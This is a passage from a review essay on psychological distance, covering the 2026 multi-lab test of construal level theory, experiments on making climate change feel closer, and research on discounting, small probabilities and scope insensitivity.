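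The negative result for social distance appears to come from a flaw in the form. Before the experiments began, a reviewer pointed out that the abstract descriptions tend to sound more pleasant than the concrete ones. For example, "showing friendliness" is a more flattering way to describe greeting someone than "saying hello". A separate group's ratings confirmed this, with a difference of 0.67 to 0.75. Participants seem to have chosen the pleasant descriptions for people like themselves, which made the socially close group look more abstract. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for pleasantness, the effect of social distance was 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. The effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12, and the other two results barely changed.

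The form was probably sensitive enough to detect an effect. In earlier trials, when the researchers directly asked people to think in abstract or concrete terms, scores on the form differed by 1.42. The distances did not seem trivial either. When participants rated how distant the near and far versions felt, the ratings differed by 0.98 for time and by more for the other three kinds of distance. Laboratories with larger differences in these ratings did not find larger effects on abstraction.

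The results also varied little between laboratories. Soderberg and colleagues had found much stronger effects in laboratory studies (0.51) than in online ones (0.15), but the 2026 project found no significant difference between the two. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had correctly predicted that the project's large sample might yield a statistically significant effect, but that its size would be below 0.2.

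### Replies from the theory's defenders

The journal that published the test has also published two commentaries on it. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* is the main defence of the theory. It argues that the project fell short of normal research standards because many participants were inattentive or answered in a non-native language, and some translations lost the intended meaning. It also calls the distance manipulations confusing, weak or confounded with pleasantness. Its reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment both show an effect of distance in time on abstraction.

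Some of these criticisms have merit. To check how distant each situation felt, Calderon and colleagues asked participants about an experiment they had not taken part in, so nobody rated the activities they had themselves imagined. Inattention was also common, with about 17% of participants failing a question about what they had been asked to imagine, and 21.5% failing it in the experiment on time. But excluding these people left the effect of time at 0.08, though the interval widened just enough to include zero. If poor translation had hidden a large effect, that effect should have appeared in countries that needed no translation, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign that results differed by country or language.

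The defenders may well be right that time has some effect. Sánchez and colleagues used a more engaging procedure and found an effect with an interval of 0.10 to 0.46. This overlaps slightly with the interval from the 2026 test, so a true effect between 0.10 and 0.16 would fit both. But that would be far smaller than the effect that made the theory famous, and it would not support the claim that all four distances work alike.

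*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, the other commentary, also raises concerns about design and measurement, but mainly objects to treating the result as a success or failure. It calls for researchers to state more openly how a theory should change as evidence accumulates. Better methods may also help. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* proposes having each person consider both near and distant events, which stops differences between people from obscuring the effect.

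### What the result leaves open

The 2026 test covers only the second of the four steps, from distance to abstraction, and measures abstraction in only one way. The form records whether people describe an action by its purpose or its method, but the theory also covers other kinds of abstract thinking. In an early study, for example, people sorted 38 objects for a camping trip into fewer groups when the trip was months away than when it was the coming weekend. Calderon and colleagues considered four other measures, but none worked as intended when they tried them on a computer. Their participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21.6, and none of the laboratories was in Africa or South America.

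Even so, the result makes the four-step explanation hard to defend. If distance reduces action by making people think abstractly, its effect is limited by how much it increases abstract thinking and how much abstract thinking reduces action. Suppose that thinking more abstractly by one standard deviation cut action by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong effect. An effect of 0.08 on abstraction would then reduce action by 0.04 standard deviations, too little for most studies to detect. With Sánchez and colleagues' estimate of 0.28, the reduction would still be only 0.14.

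Distance might affect behaviour without making people think more abstractly. They may give less weight to later harms, or care less about strangers. Calderon and colleagues did not measure behaviour, and they encourage other researchers to look for explanations of earlier findings that do not rely on the theory. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four studies of how harshly people judge wrongdoing and how warmly they judge good deeds. Distance in time had no systematic effect on these judgments, but social distance made them more extreme, as Trope and Liberman had found.

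A message can also make people think concretely without making anything feel closer, since direct instructions changed scores on the Behavior Identification Form far more than any of the four distances did. For example, a message could describe a flood street by street while still setting it in 2080. The form does not measure whether that would lead anyone to act.

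## Whether climate change feels distant, and whether bringing it closer leads to action

Even if distance hardly changes how abstractly people think, they might still do less about a threat that feels far away. For years, campaigners and governments have assumed that most people see climate change as a problem for other places and later decades, and that people would do more about it if it felt closer. Polls contradict the first assumption. Experiments give the second some support when they measure beliefs, feelings or small steps to protect oneself, but much less when they measure sacrifices for a common cause.

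### The advice and the survey behind it

Some guides to climate communication warn that photographs of polar bears on melting ice make the problem feel remote, according to Grist, an American environmental news site. A handbook for members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, describes the public as seeing global warming as distant from daily life. Guides for scientists, health experts, transport workers and astronauts recommend talking about local effects, as does the Australian Psychological Society. This might mean telling people how many more extremely hot days their town now has.

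Many writers support this advice with a British survey. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, analysed face-to-face interviews with 1,822 people from early 2010. The respondents did not, on the whole, think of climate change as something that happens elsewhere:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is likely to affect my local area | 52.6% | 30% |
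| It is likely to have a big impact on people like me | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| It will mostly affect areas far away | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| It will mostly affect developing countries | 45.8% | 36.1% |

Among respondents, 41% said Britain was already feeling the effects of climate change, and very few thought they were more than 50 years away or would never come.

By 2023, other publications had cited the survey more than 1,300 times. Anne van Valkengoed, an environmental psychologist at the University of Groningen, told Grist that they often cite it as if it had found the opposite. As recently as 2026, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues) cited it for the view that people often perceive climate change as a distant threat. Publicity may have contributed to this misreading. In the University of Nottingham's press release about the survey, *Climate change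 message needs to be closer to home to hit home* (2012), the lead author, Alexa Spence, said that people would be more likely to act sustainably if climate change became more real to them. The release also gives the 52.6% figure.

Some of the survey's results support the advice. People who expected climate change to soon affect their own area and people like themselves were more worried about it and more prepared to cut their energy use. Together, the measures of distance accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern.

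But one of those measures, "uncertainty", combined answers about whether climate change is happening, whether humans cause it, whether scientists agree and whether people exaggerate it. Someone who thinks climate change is exaggerated has no reason to worry or to save energy, however near its effects are said to be. So part of the link between distance and inaction reflects disbelief. A single round of interviews also cannot show whether feeling close to the problem makes people worry, or whether people who worry look for signs of it nearby.

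However, respondents who thought climate change would mostly hurt developing countries were more prepared to save energy. Spence and colleagues therefore advised communicators to describe some distant effects as well as local ones.

### What polls show

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) is the fullest review of the evidence, covering opinion polls, correlational studies and experiments. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) gives some of the polling figures. In 12 of 27 polls, consistent majorities thought climate change was already under way, or would be within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. In another poll, 82% of European, 76% of American and 98% of Chinese respondents said it affected their everyday lives.

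The sense that climate change is close goes back decades. In 1997, 48% of Americans told Gallup that global warming was already happening. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70% saw climate change as a threat to their own country within 20 years, and 41% called the threat very serious.

People can accept all this and still feel that the worst will happen to someone else. In one British poll, only 21% said that climate change had already affected them significantly. According to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, people remain more likely to expect harm to others than to themselves, and Americans have kept this view even as climate change has affected communities across the country. This expectation may be correct for a comfortable resident of a rich country. *A systematic review of the psychological distance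 of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) also describes studies in which people wrote freely about climate change and brought up distance unprompted, most often geographical distance. The distance that remains is relative, since most people think climate change is happening where they live and is worse elsewhere.

Van Valkengoed and colleagues warn that if communicators keep repeating that the public sees climate change as remote, people may conclude that nobody else cares and do less themselves. Only 6% of the guides that recommended local messages mentioned that the evidence for them was weak. The psychologist Ben Newell raises the same worry in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, and admits that in talks he has often used the idea that people see climate change as remote, because it starts conversations.

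The warning is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. The closest test comes from the 63-country experiment, where one of the 11 messages told participants what share of people in their country called climate change a global emergency. The message had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share information. If telling people the truth about others' concern changes so little, an occasional misleading remark may not change much either, though years of such remarks could.

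### Do people who feel closer do more?

Keller and colleagues reviewed 84 studies of distance and climate change, 25 of which used questionnaires to look for correlations. Many found that people who saw climate change as closer were more willing to cut emissions or prepare for its effects. Others found no direct relationship, or one that depended on how concerned people were, as in the British survey. Some studies that van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed found the reverse. People who expected serious consequences for society but mild ones for themselves strongly supported climate policy, particularly if they thought developing countries would suffer.

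Flaws in the questionnaires explain some of the disagreement. Several asked whether the effects would be felt mostly nearby or mostly far away, so people who expected them everywhere had no good answer. Other studies averaged all four kinds of distance into a single score, although an effect can be close in one way and distant in another. In one study, for example, children who asked a panel of experts about climate change tended to place its present effects further away on the map than its future ones.

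Distance can also mean different things to different people. In an experiment described by Keller and colleagues, people divided climate funds among countries. Some gave more to countries close to their own because they identified with those countries, while others gave more to the furthest country, perhaps because it seemed the most vulnerable. Averaged together, the two groups would seem unaffected by distance, although it strongly influenced both.

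### Thirty experiments

Experiments can test cause and effect by choosing at random who gets the closer message. Typically, some people watch a video about climate damage in their own region, others watch one about damage abroad, and then all say what they intend to do. Van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 30 experiments that tried to increase climate action by reducing distance. More than 80% found no evidence that this worked.

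The messages may have failed because they did not make climate change feel closer. Keller and colleagues checked this for 23 experiments that described near or distant effects and then measured how distant climate change felt or how abstractly people thought. Thirteen experiments changed every kind of distance they aimed to change, seven changed some and three changed none. This explains a few of the failures, but not most.

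Small samples are a more serious problem, because an experiment with few participants can miss a real effect. Several of the experiments had fewer than 200 participants. If closeness raised action by 0.1 standard deviations and each experiment compared two groups of 100 people, only about 11% of the experiments would detect the effect, and the results would look much as they do now. If the effect were 0.4 standard deviations, about 80% would detect it, but most of the 30 experiments found no effect. The results therefore make a large effect very unlikely but leave room for a small one.

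Making climate change feel closer has sometimes had an effect. In 2017, Jones, Hine and Marks showed 333 Australians videos that presented climate change as either near or distant. Those who saw the nearer version were more concerned and reported stronger intentions to act. Their experiment became the model for one of the messages in a much larger test.

### The 63-country experiment

In the 63-country experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, participants received either one of 11 messages or, for comparison, a passage from *Great Expectations*. The message about distance gave examples of recent natural disasters that climate change had caused in the participant's own country (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*). Participants who received it then wrote about the effects of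 climate change on their community.

This message raised belief the most, by 2.3 points (credible range 1.6 to 2.9) on a scale from 0 to 100 for statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency". Average belief was already 85.7, which left little room for a gain, and the message had the most effect on people who were unsure. It also increased support for climate policy among people with moderate to high initial belief, but had little effect on sceptics' support.

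The survey ended with a tree-planting task. Participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page completed. Participants could stop at any time and could complete at most eight pages. On average they completed 5.2, and about half completed all eight. People who had just read and written about disasters close to home seemed to complete fewer pages than a comparison group who had read Dickens. So did people given any of three other messages, including the one meant to stir up negative emotion.

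The researchers think that time may explain this. A participant who is willing to spend 20 minutes on a survey has less time left for planting trees after a five-minute message than after a one-minute message, even if the longer one makes them slightly keener to plant. The four messages that reduced planting were the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for the time people spent on each message, five others appeared to increase planting, including a short statement that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of global warming.

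The distance message was not among the five, so the explanation might explain away the harm but does not show a hidden benefit. The adjustment is also weak evidence, partly because the researchers had not planned it. Each message had its own typical length, so a statistical model can hardly separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of the time it took. Participants also chose how long to spend on the message, and those who spent longer probably differed from those who rushed.

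Another possible explanation is that reading about disasters made planting a few trees seem futile. Or participants may have felt they had already done their bit by supporting climate policies a few minutes earlier. The researchers doubt this second explanation, because people who supported more policies also planted more trees. But that comparison is between different people. An environmentalist could support more policies and plant more trees than a sceptic, yet still plant fewer trees than they would have without answering the policy questions first.

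Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues also divided the comparison group in each country into a more liberal and a more conservative half. The liberal half scored 6.5 points higher on belief (80.7 against 74.2), but the two halves planted almost the same number of trees (5.02 and 5.09). This gives little reason to expect much extra planting from a message that raises belief by 2.3 points.

In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted how the messages would affect American participants. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support more accurately than the public did, but neither group predicted the effects on behaviour more accurately than simply assuming that no message would have any effect.

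### A task that controls for time

A later experiment tested the time explanation with a task in which helping took no extra time. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 3,055 participants in six countries, drawn from the same project. On each of 24 turns, participants could earn a little for charity by resting for ten seconds, or earn more by clicking on boxes for ten seconds. The hardest turns required clicking at close to their own top speed. Half of the turns raised money for a charity that reduces carbon emissions, and half for one that provides food.

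People in the comparison group worked more often for the food charity, while those who had received the distance message worked about equally for both, a change in the gap of about 3.6 percentage points in favour of the climate charity. This is the best evidence so far that making climate change feel closer can lead to real effort. It also suggests that the tree-planting task may have hidden a small benefit.

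The evidence is still fragile. Cutler and colleagues tested 11 messages against one comparison group of 283 people. If that group happened to be unusually keen on the food charity, several messages would look effective at once, as three did. The result for the distance message (p = 0.012) would not be significant after a strict correction for 11 tests, which requires p below about 0.0045. Nearly half of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task were left out of the analysis, most because they missed too many turns. The measure also compares two charities, so it would rise whether people worked more for the climate or less to provide food.

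### The wildfire email

The strongest result from outside a survey comes from Australia. For *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, Nobel and Hiscox (2025) worked with a large bank that emailed 12,985 customers in wildfire-prone areas in the weeks before the 2023 fire season. All the emails gave advice on protecting the customer's home, and a random half also mentioned the customer's suburb by name.

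Of the 6,524 people who got the general email, 31 (0.48%) clicked the link to learn more, compared with 62 (0.96%) of the 6,461 whose email named their suburb. This doubling is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true increase in the odds could be anywhere from a third to more than threefold. The bank also recorded 4 visits to the page itself from the first group and 19 from the second. Nobel and Hiscox had planned to use visits as their main measure but switched to clicks because the bank's system missed some visits. The share of people who opened the email was 53.2% for the general version and 54.9% for the suburb version, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

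In absolute terms the effect is tiny. The personalised email produced about one extra click for every 200 emails sent, and more than 99% of the people who received it did not click. Since an email costs almost nothing to send, this could still be worthwhile for a bank with a million customers, which might get about 5,000 more people to read the advice. But clicking a link takes much less effort than protecting a house from fire, which means clearing the gutters and keeping the garden cut back year after year. The experiment did not measure whether anyone did this.

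It is also unclear why the suburb's name mattered. Nobel and Hiscox suggest that it made the danger feel closer and drew on people's attachment to where they live. It may equally have made the email stand out in a crowded inbox, or told readers that the bank considered their suburb to be at risk. In that last case, the response would be quite different from a response to a message about emissions, because a homeowner who learns that fires threaten the suburb has a better reason to prepare and keeps the benefit of doing so.

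### Personal stories written with AI

To make a danger feel personal, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went much further than putting a name in an email. In *The As-If Machine*, people write a story, with an AI system's help, in which a policy failure disrupts their own lives. The system asks about the writer's circumstances, writes an opening scene to fit them and suggests the next few words whenever the writer pauses. The writer can accept or ignore each suggestion.

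One experiment was about science funding and had 1,007 American participants. Some used the system to write about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the other experiment, which had 894 participants, some used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same topic and with people who used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

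| Response | Comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the issue | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling close to the issue | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Writing the story brought both issues closer by nearly the same amount, but it strongly changed attitudes only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite issue over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to it. In the science experiment, the gains were also concentrated among people who knew little about the topic.

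The two experiments also used different questions, however. The first measured attitudes with only two, one of which asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. The second used seven, about the importance of satellite security, spending and voting. Ashkinaze and colleagues changed the questions because answers to the first set had barely changed and they could not tell why. The change of questionnaire may therefore explain some of the difference between the topics. Participants also answered straight after writing, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted or whether anyone voted differently.

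The participants' comments suggest one reason a personal story might fail to change political views. In the first experiment, about 13% of those who said what had not worked had become so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about science funding as a policy. Others did not believe the details. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem but struck others as unrealistic.

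Powdthavee and colleagues gave 1,654 Americans with a child aged 15 or under one of three descriptions of life in 2050. Each described a future with strong climate policies and a future without them. The first group read a factual report, the second read an AI-written letter from a stranger living in 2050, and the third read a letter in the voice of their own child, based on the child's name, age, gender and location.

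Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on the share of parents who gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Support fell by 0.01 and 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, and the share who donated rose by 3 and 4 percentage points, which could be chance. The letter from the parent's own child did no better than the stranger's. Parents who read either letter also thought the good future was less likely than did parents who read the report. A vivid account of two possible futures may have made the better one seem implausibly good.

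This experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of closeness than its design suggests, because the letters did not measurably reduce felt distance. It was also too small to rule out small effects. In the 63-country experiment, writing a letter to a child raised policy support more than any other message, but only by the equivalent of about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. Powdthavee and colleagues cannot exclude an effect of that size for the stranger's letter. Writing may also affect people more than reading does, since participants in both the 63-country experiment and the As-If Machine did at least some of the writing themselves. Powdthavee and colleagues excluded parents who had not read both futures, which left 659 in the report group but only 480 in the group with letters from their own child. If less interested parents were more likely to give up on the letters, these exclusions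 should have made the letters look more effective.

### Which responses closeness changes

Messages that make a threat seem closer most reliably change what people feel and, slightly, what they believe. They can raise concern, and a personal story can make even satellite security feel personally relevant. Most people already expect climate change to affect their own area, so such messages have less room to make it seem closer.

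Support for policies depends on the policy and on how settled people's opinions are. In a survey described by Keller and colleagues, people who saw climate change as close in time were more supportive of climate policy in general, but no more supportive of measures that would require personal sacrifice, such as restrictions on meat and fossil-fuel cars. The large gain in attitudes to satellite security came on a topic that few people had thought about, and the questions did not involve any sacrifice.

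Bringing climate change closer has the least effect on action. The clearest gain was in clicks on a link about protecting one's own home, while the gain in effort for a climate charity was small and uncertain. Closeness seems to work best when people learn of a danger they can reduce themselves. It gives them less reason to cut their emissions, because a flood on their street doesn't make one household's cuts any more effective at preventing the next flood.

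Newell suggests convincing people that they can act and that their actions will work, and making those actions cheaper and easier. The first part of this advice has not yet done any better at getting people to act. In the 63-country experiment, a message about protests and other joint efforts that had succeeded raised belief and policy support among both liberals and conservatives, but it did not get people to plant more trees. A five-minute message cannot test whether making actions cheaper and easier would work.

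## How people weigh delay, small probabilities and very large harms

People may do less about a distant danger because a harm matters less to them the later it comes. Economists discount later harms deliberately. They multiply the size of a loss by its probability, then reduce the result for each year until the harm arrives. People's own judgments depart from this calculation at every step, and some departures make them do too little about a risk while others make them do too much.

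### Two formulas for delay

The standard method in economics is exponential discounting. A harm of size A that arrives in t years has a present value of

V = A / (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate. Each year of delay removes the same share of what is left. At 5% a year, a harm 50 years away keeps about 9% of its weight, and at 1% it keeps about 61%. Ten million deaths in 50 years' time therefore count for about 870,000 deaths today at the higher rate and 6.1 million at the lower one.

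Economists have argued over which discount rate to use in climate policy. According to CORE Econ's economics textbook, in *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth*, William Nordhaus used 4.3% and Nicholas Stern 1.4%. A harm a century away gets 1.5% of the weight of the same harm today at Nordhaus's rate, and 25% at Stern's. Much of the gap arises because Nordhaus included people's preference for consuming sooner, while Stern gave every generation's wellbeing equal weight. Nordhaus's critics replied that people's impatience about their own lives is no reason to discount the needs of others.

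Individuals seem far more impatient than models of whole economies assume. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, compared with around 5% in those models. At 33% a year, ten million deaths 50 years from now would count for about six deaths today. Hardly anyone would defend that conclusion, and a constant yearly rate probably describes people's thinking poorly.

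Many psychologists prefer a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here D is the delay in years and k measures how steeply a person discounts. The first years of delay reduce a harm's weight a lot, and later years reduce it very little. If k is 0.33, a harm 50 years away has about 6% of the weight it would have today, so ten million deaths then count the same as nearly 600,000 deaths now.

Hyperbolic discounting can make people reverse their preferences. Suppose the discount rate k is 0.35 a year and someone can have $100 now or $120 in a year. The later sum is worth 120/1.35, or $89, so they take the $100. If both payments are ten years further off, the $100 is worth 100/4.5, or $22, and the $120 is worth 120/4.85, or $25, so they prefer to wait. When the ten years are up, they will change their mind and take the $100. In the same way, a household could sincerely plan to pay for flood protection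 some years from now and then put it off when the bill comes. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because the ten extra years shrink both sums by the same share.

A reversal may, however, reflect doubt about payment rather than impatience. Cavatorta and Groom (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting in the Absence of Credibility*, show mathematically that people who discount exponentially can make the same choices if they doubt that later payments will arrive. Suppose someone discounts by 5% a year and thinks any delayed payment has an 80% chance of arriving. For them, $120 next year is worth 120 × 0.8/1.05, or about $91, so they take $100 now. If both payments are years away, both are equally doubtful, so they choose the $120. Experimenters who do not convince participants that they will be paid may therefore mistake distrust for impatience.

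### Gains, losses and clean air

Some earlier studies had suggested that people discount the environment less than money. But they tended to compare environmental losses for other people with sums of money for the participant, so Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, set up a fairer comparison. They asked people to choose between outcomes now and outcomes in one or ten years, and adjusted the later amount until the two seemed equally good or equally bad. In one of their studies, 118 people from the American postcodes with the worst air gave these average answers:

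| Outcome | Amount now | Equivalent in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Winning money | $250 | $395 |
| Paying a fine | $250 | $267.50 |
| Cleaner air (points on the US Air Quality Index) | 40 | 58 |
| Dirtier air (same index) | 40 | 45.2 |
| Better health | 12 weeks | 21.2 weeks |
| Worse health | 12 weeks | 11.9 weeks |

Participants discounted clean air about as steeply as money, but they discounted gains much more steeply than losses. They wanted a much larger gain in return for waiting, but would accept only a slightly larger loss to postpone it. Between a quarter and two-fifths of them, depending on the outcome, did not mind when the loss came or preferred it sooner. In a smaller study by Hardisty and Weber, people who discounted money gains steeply also tended to discount cleaner air steeply, but their answers about gains did not predict their answers about losses.

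Gong, Krantz and Weber, in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses*, also found that Chinese and American participants discounted gains more than losses. Participants discounted the benefits of using nature more steeply than money, but discounted the value of nature's existence at about the same rate as money.

These results weaken the argument that impatience causes inaction on catastrophes. Someone who pays now to prevent a later harm is choosing between two losses, and the table shows that people discount losses of money and air quality by only 7% to 13% a year, and health losses not at all. If they think of prevention as buying a future gain, such as cleaner air, they may discount it much more steeply, which would be a reason to describe a policy by the harm it avoids. But the choices were hypothetical and Hardisty and Weber tested no delay longer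 than ten years, so the results are weak evidence about how people weigh a harm fifty years away.

### Doubting that the benefits will arrive

Policies against distant harms require voters to accept losses now for benefits that depend on later governments. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and J. Scott Matthews studied whether voters dislike waiting for the benefits or doubt that governments will deliver them. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) is an early report of their experiment, in which 1,067 Americans read about a reform of Social Security, the state pension. The reform would raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to prevent larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. Jacobs and Matthews randomly told participants that the trouble would begin in 5, 10 or 40 years.

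Support for the reform was 0.10 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the benefits were 40 years away than when they were 5 years away. This is a moderate effect, similar to the gap between people with and without a college degree. Jacobs and Matthews then divided participants by whether they thought the government wasted a lot of tax money. Among those who did, the longer delay cut willingness to pay by 18 points out of 100 when the question stressed personal cost and the text offered no reassurance that the reform would work. Among people who trusted the government with money, the delay made no detectable difference.

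In *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) conclude that much of the bias towards the present comes from uncertainty about whether policies will work as intended and whether politicians will keep their commitments. They find little evidence of impatience.

The 2008 results are less decisive than that conclusion suggests. The pattern appeared for only one of three questions about trust, and it became clear only when Jacobs and Matthews narrowed the analysis to the question about personal cost. They also tried to raise confidence by telling some participants that experts agreed the plan would work, but this barely changed expectations. Because they measured trust rather than manipulating it, other differences between people who trust the government and people who don't may explain the pattern.

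Later research supports the importance of trust. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021), in *Governing for Future Generations*, surveyed 4,723 people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies to reduce global warming or public debt. Trust in parliament predicted support better than concern for future generations did. People who expected living standards to rise were also more willing to make sacrifices. They would have been less willing if they had discounted the future for a reason common among economists, that later generations will be richer and so need less help. Trust may explain this too, since people who trust the government tend to expect both that policies will work and that life will get better. These are correlations, so they don't show that gaining trust would increase support.

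Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested whether people prefer sooner benefits because they want to live to see them. The study asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between pairs of life-saving policies that differed in cost, lives saved and delay. People preferred policies that paid off sooner, but there was no extra drop in support when the benefits would arrive after their own deaths. Those over 55 disliked moving a benefit from 65 to 100 years away about as much as moving it from 10 to 30 years away, although hardly any of them would be alive in 65 years. Selfishness therefore explains little of the preference. The number of lives saved mattered more than timing, and participants much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their lifetimes.

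There is still some evidence that caring more about the future increases support for action. *Valuing the Future* (2024) followed 9,500 Americans from 2010 to 2014 and compared the 187 who became parents with similar people who did not. Parenthood raised support for immediate action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points. In two further experiments, prompting people to think about children lengthened their time horizons and raised support for climate policy. Barnfield found that parents and non-parents reacted to delay in much the same way, so parenthood may make people care more about a particular problem without making them more patient in general.

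How politicians can win support for policies with distant benefits depends on why voters discount those benefits. If voters are impatient, politicians have to bring the benefits forward or add smaller ones that arrive early. If voters doubt the promise, politicians have to make it credible, for example with a protected fund or an independent body that later governments cannot easily raid. Suppose that in each of the next 40 years there is a 3% chance that a government cancels a programme. The programme has a 30% chance of lasting long enough to deliver its benefit, so even a perfectly patient voter would value that benefit 70% less. Cutting the yearly chance of cancellation to 1% raises the chance of survival to 67%, which more than doubles the benefit's value to the voter without any change in patience. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods with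 their taxes*, found in online experiments that Americans' support for tax-funded investment depended on how much they trusted the institution that would carry it out.

The chance of extinction is itself a reason to discount the future. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a purely selfish person discounts by the yearly chance of their own death plus the yearly chance of human extinction. Someone who cares about their descendants can partly make up for their own death by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take the risk of extinction more seriously become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it.

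If humanity faces a constant 1% chance of extinction each year, it can expect to survive about 100 more years, and cutting this year's risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 0.1 years. If the risk is 0.1% a year, it can expect about 1,000 years, and the same cut adds a whole year. This depends on the danger lasting. If the risk is high for a few decades and then falls, surviving those decades is worth a great deal. The paradox is a theoretical result, and Growiec and Prettner did not test whether people behave this way when they learn of a risk of extinction.

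### Small probabilities

People also distort probabilities. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from choices between described gambles, small chances get a "decision weight" higher than their probability, and large chances get a lower one. Their 1992 estimates for losses give a 1% chance a weight of about 4%. Chances that people learn from experience tend to get less weight, as the clicking experiments showed.

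The weights also change most steeply near zero. Cutting a risk from 1% to zero removes about 4 points of weight, while cutting one from 50% to 49% removes about 0.6, although the expected benefit is the same. We would therefore expect people to pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it by the same amount, so policies will look less attractive when they address dangers that can only be reduced.

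Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1979 that people either exaggerate very unlikely events or ignore them altogether. Even practised forecasters sometimes ignore them. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that 7 of 163 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear extinction. Some may have meant "too small to bother with". But for someone who really believes the chance is zero, the expected harm is also zero, however large the catastrophe, so no precaution is justified.

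Whether people round a small risk down to zero may depend on the period over which it is stated. A danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking each year sounds negligible, but over 50 years it has about a 5% chance of striking at least once (1 − 0.999^50).

Strong feelings can make people overreact to unlikely harms. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a possible outcome provokes intense emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid either a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the median rose only from $7 to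 $10, although the chance was 99 times higher.

The students only imagined the shock, and a laboratory shock is much milder than a disaster. But if the finding applies to catastrophes, people who feel nothing about a 1% danger might ignore it, while people who dread it might give it far too much attention. Frightening people would then be a poor way to get a proportionate response. People frightened by a 10% chance would stay nearly as frightened if new evidence cut it to 1%, and would give little credit to a policy that halved the risk.

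### Very large numbers

In the expected-loss calculation, a harm a hundred times larger counts a hundred times as much. People often treat it as only slightly worse, a tendency known as scope insensitivity. In a well-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

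People who give similar prices for protecting 2,000 and 200,000 birds may still think the larger number is worth more. Hardisty and Weber point out that people asked to price some part of the environment often express how strongly they feel about it, or what seems a fair contribution, and either could reasonably be the same for any number of birds.

The psychologist Paul Slovic has a different explanation, which he calls psychic numbing. He argues that numbers evoke little feeling, and that each additional death moves people less than the one before. If feeling grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, a disaster that killed 10,000 times as many people would feel only 100 times as bad. People may also judge the number of lives saved as a share of the total at risk. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes a 1997 study in which people thought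 it better to save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000.

Some psychologists make the stronger claim that compassion falls as the number of victims rises. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) write in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* that people often become less willing to donate as that number increases. In a study described in *Compassion Fade*, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to a costly treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same total needed in each case. People tended to feel more distress and compassion for a single identified child than for a group.

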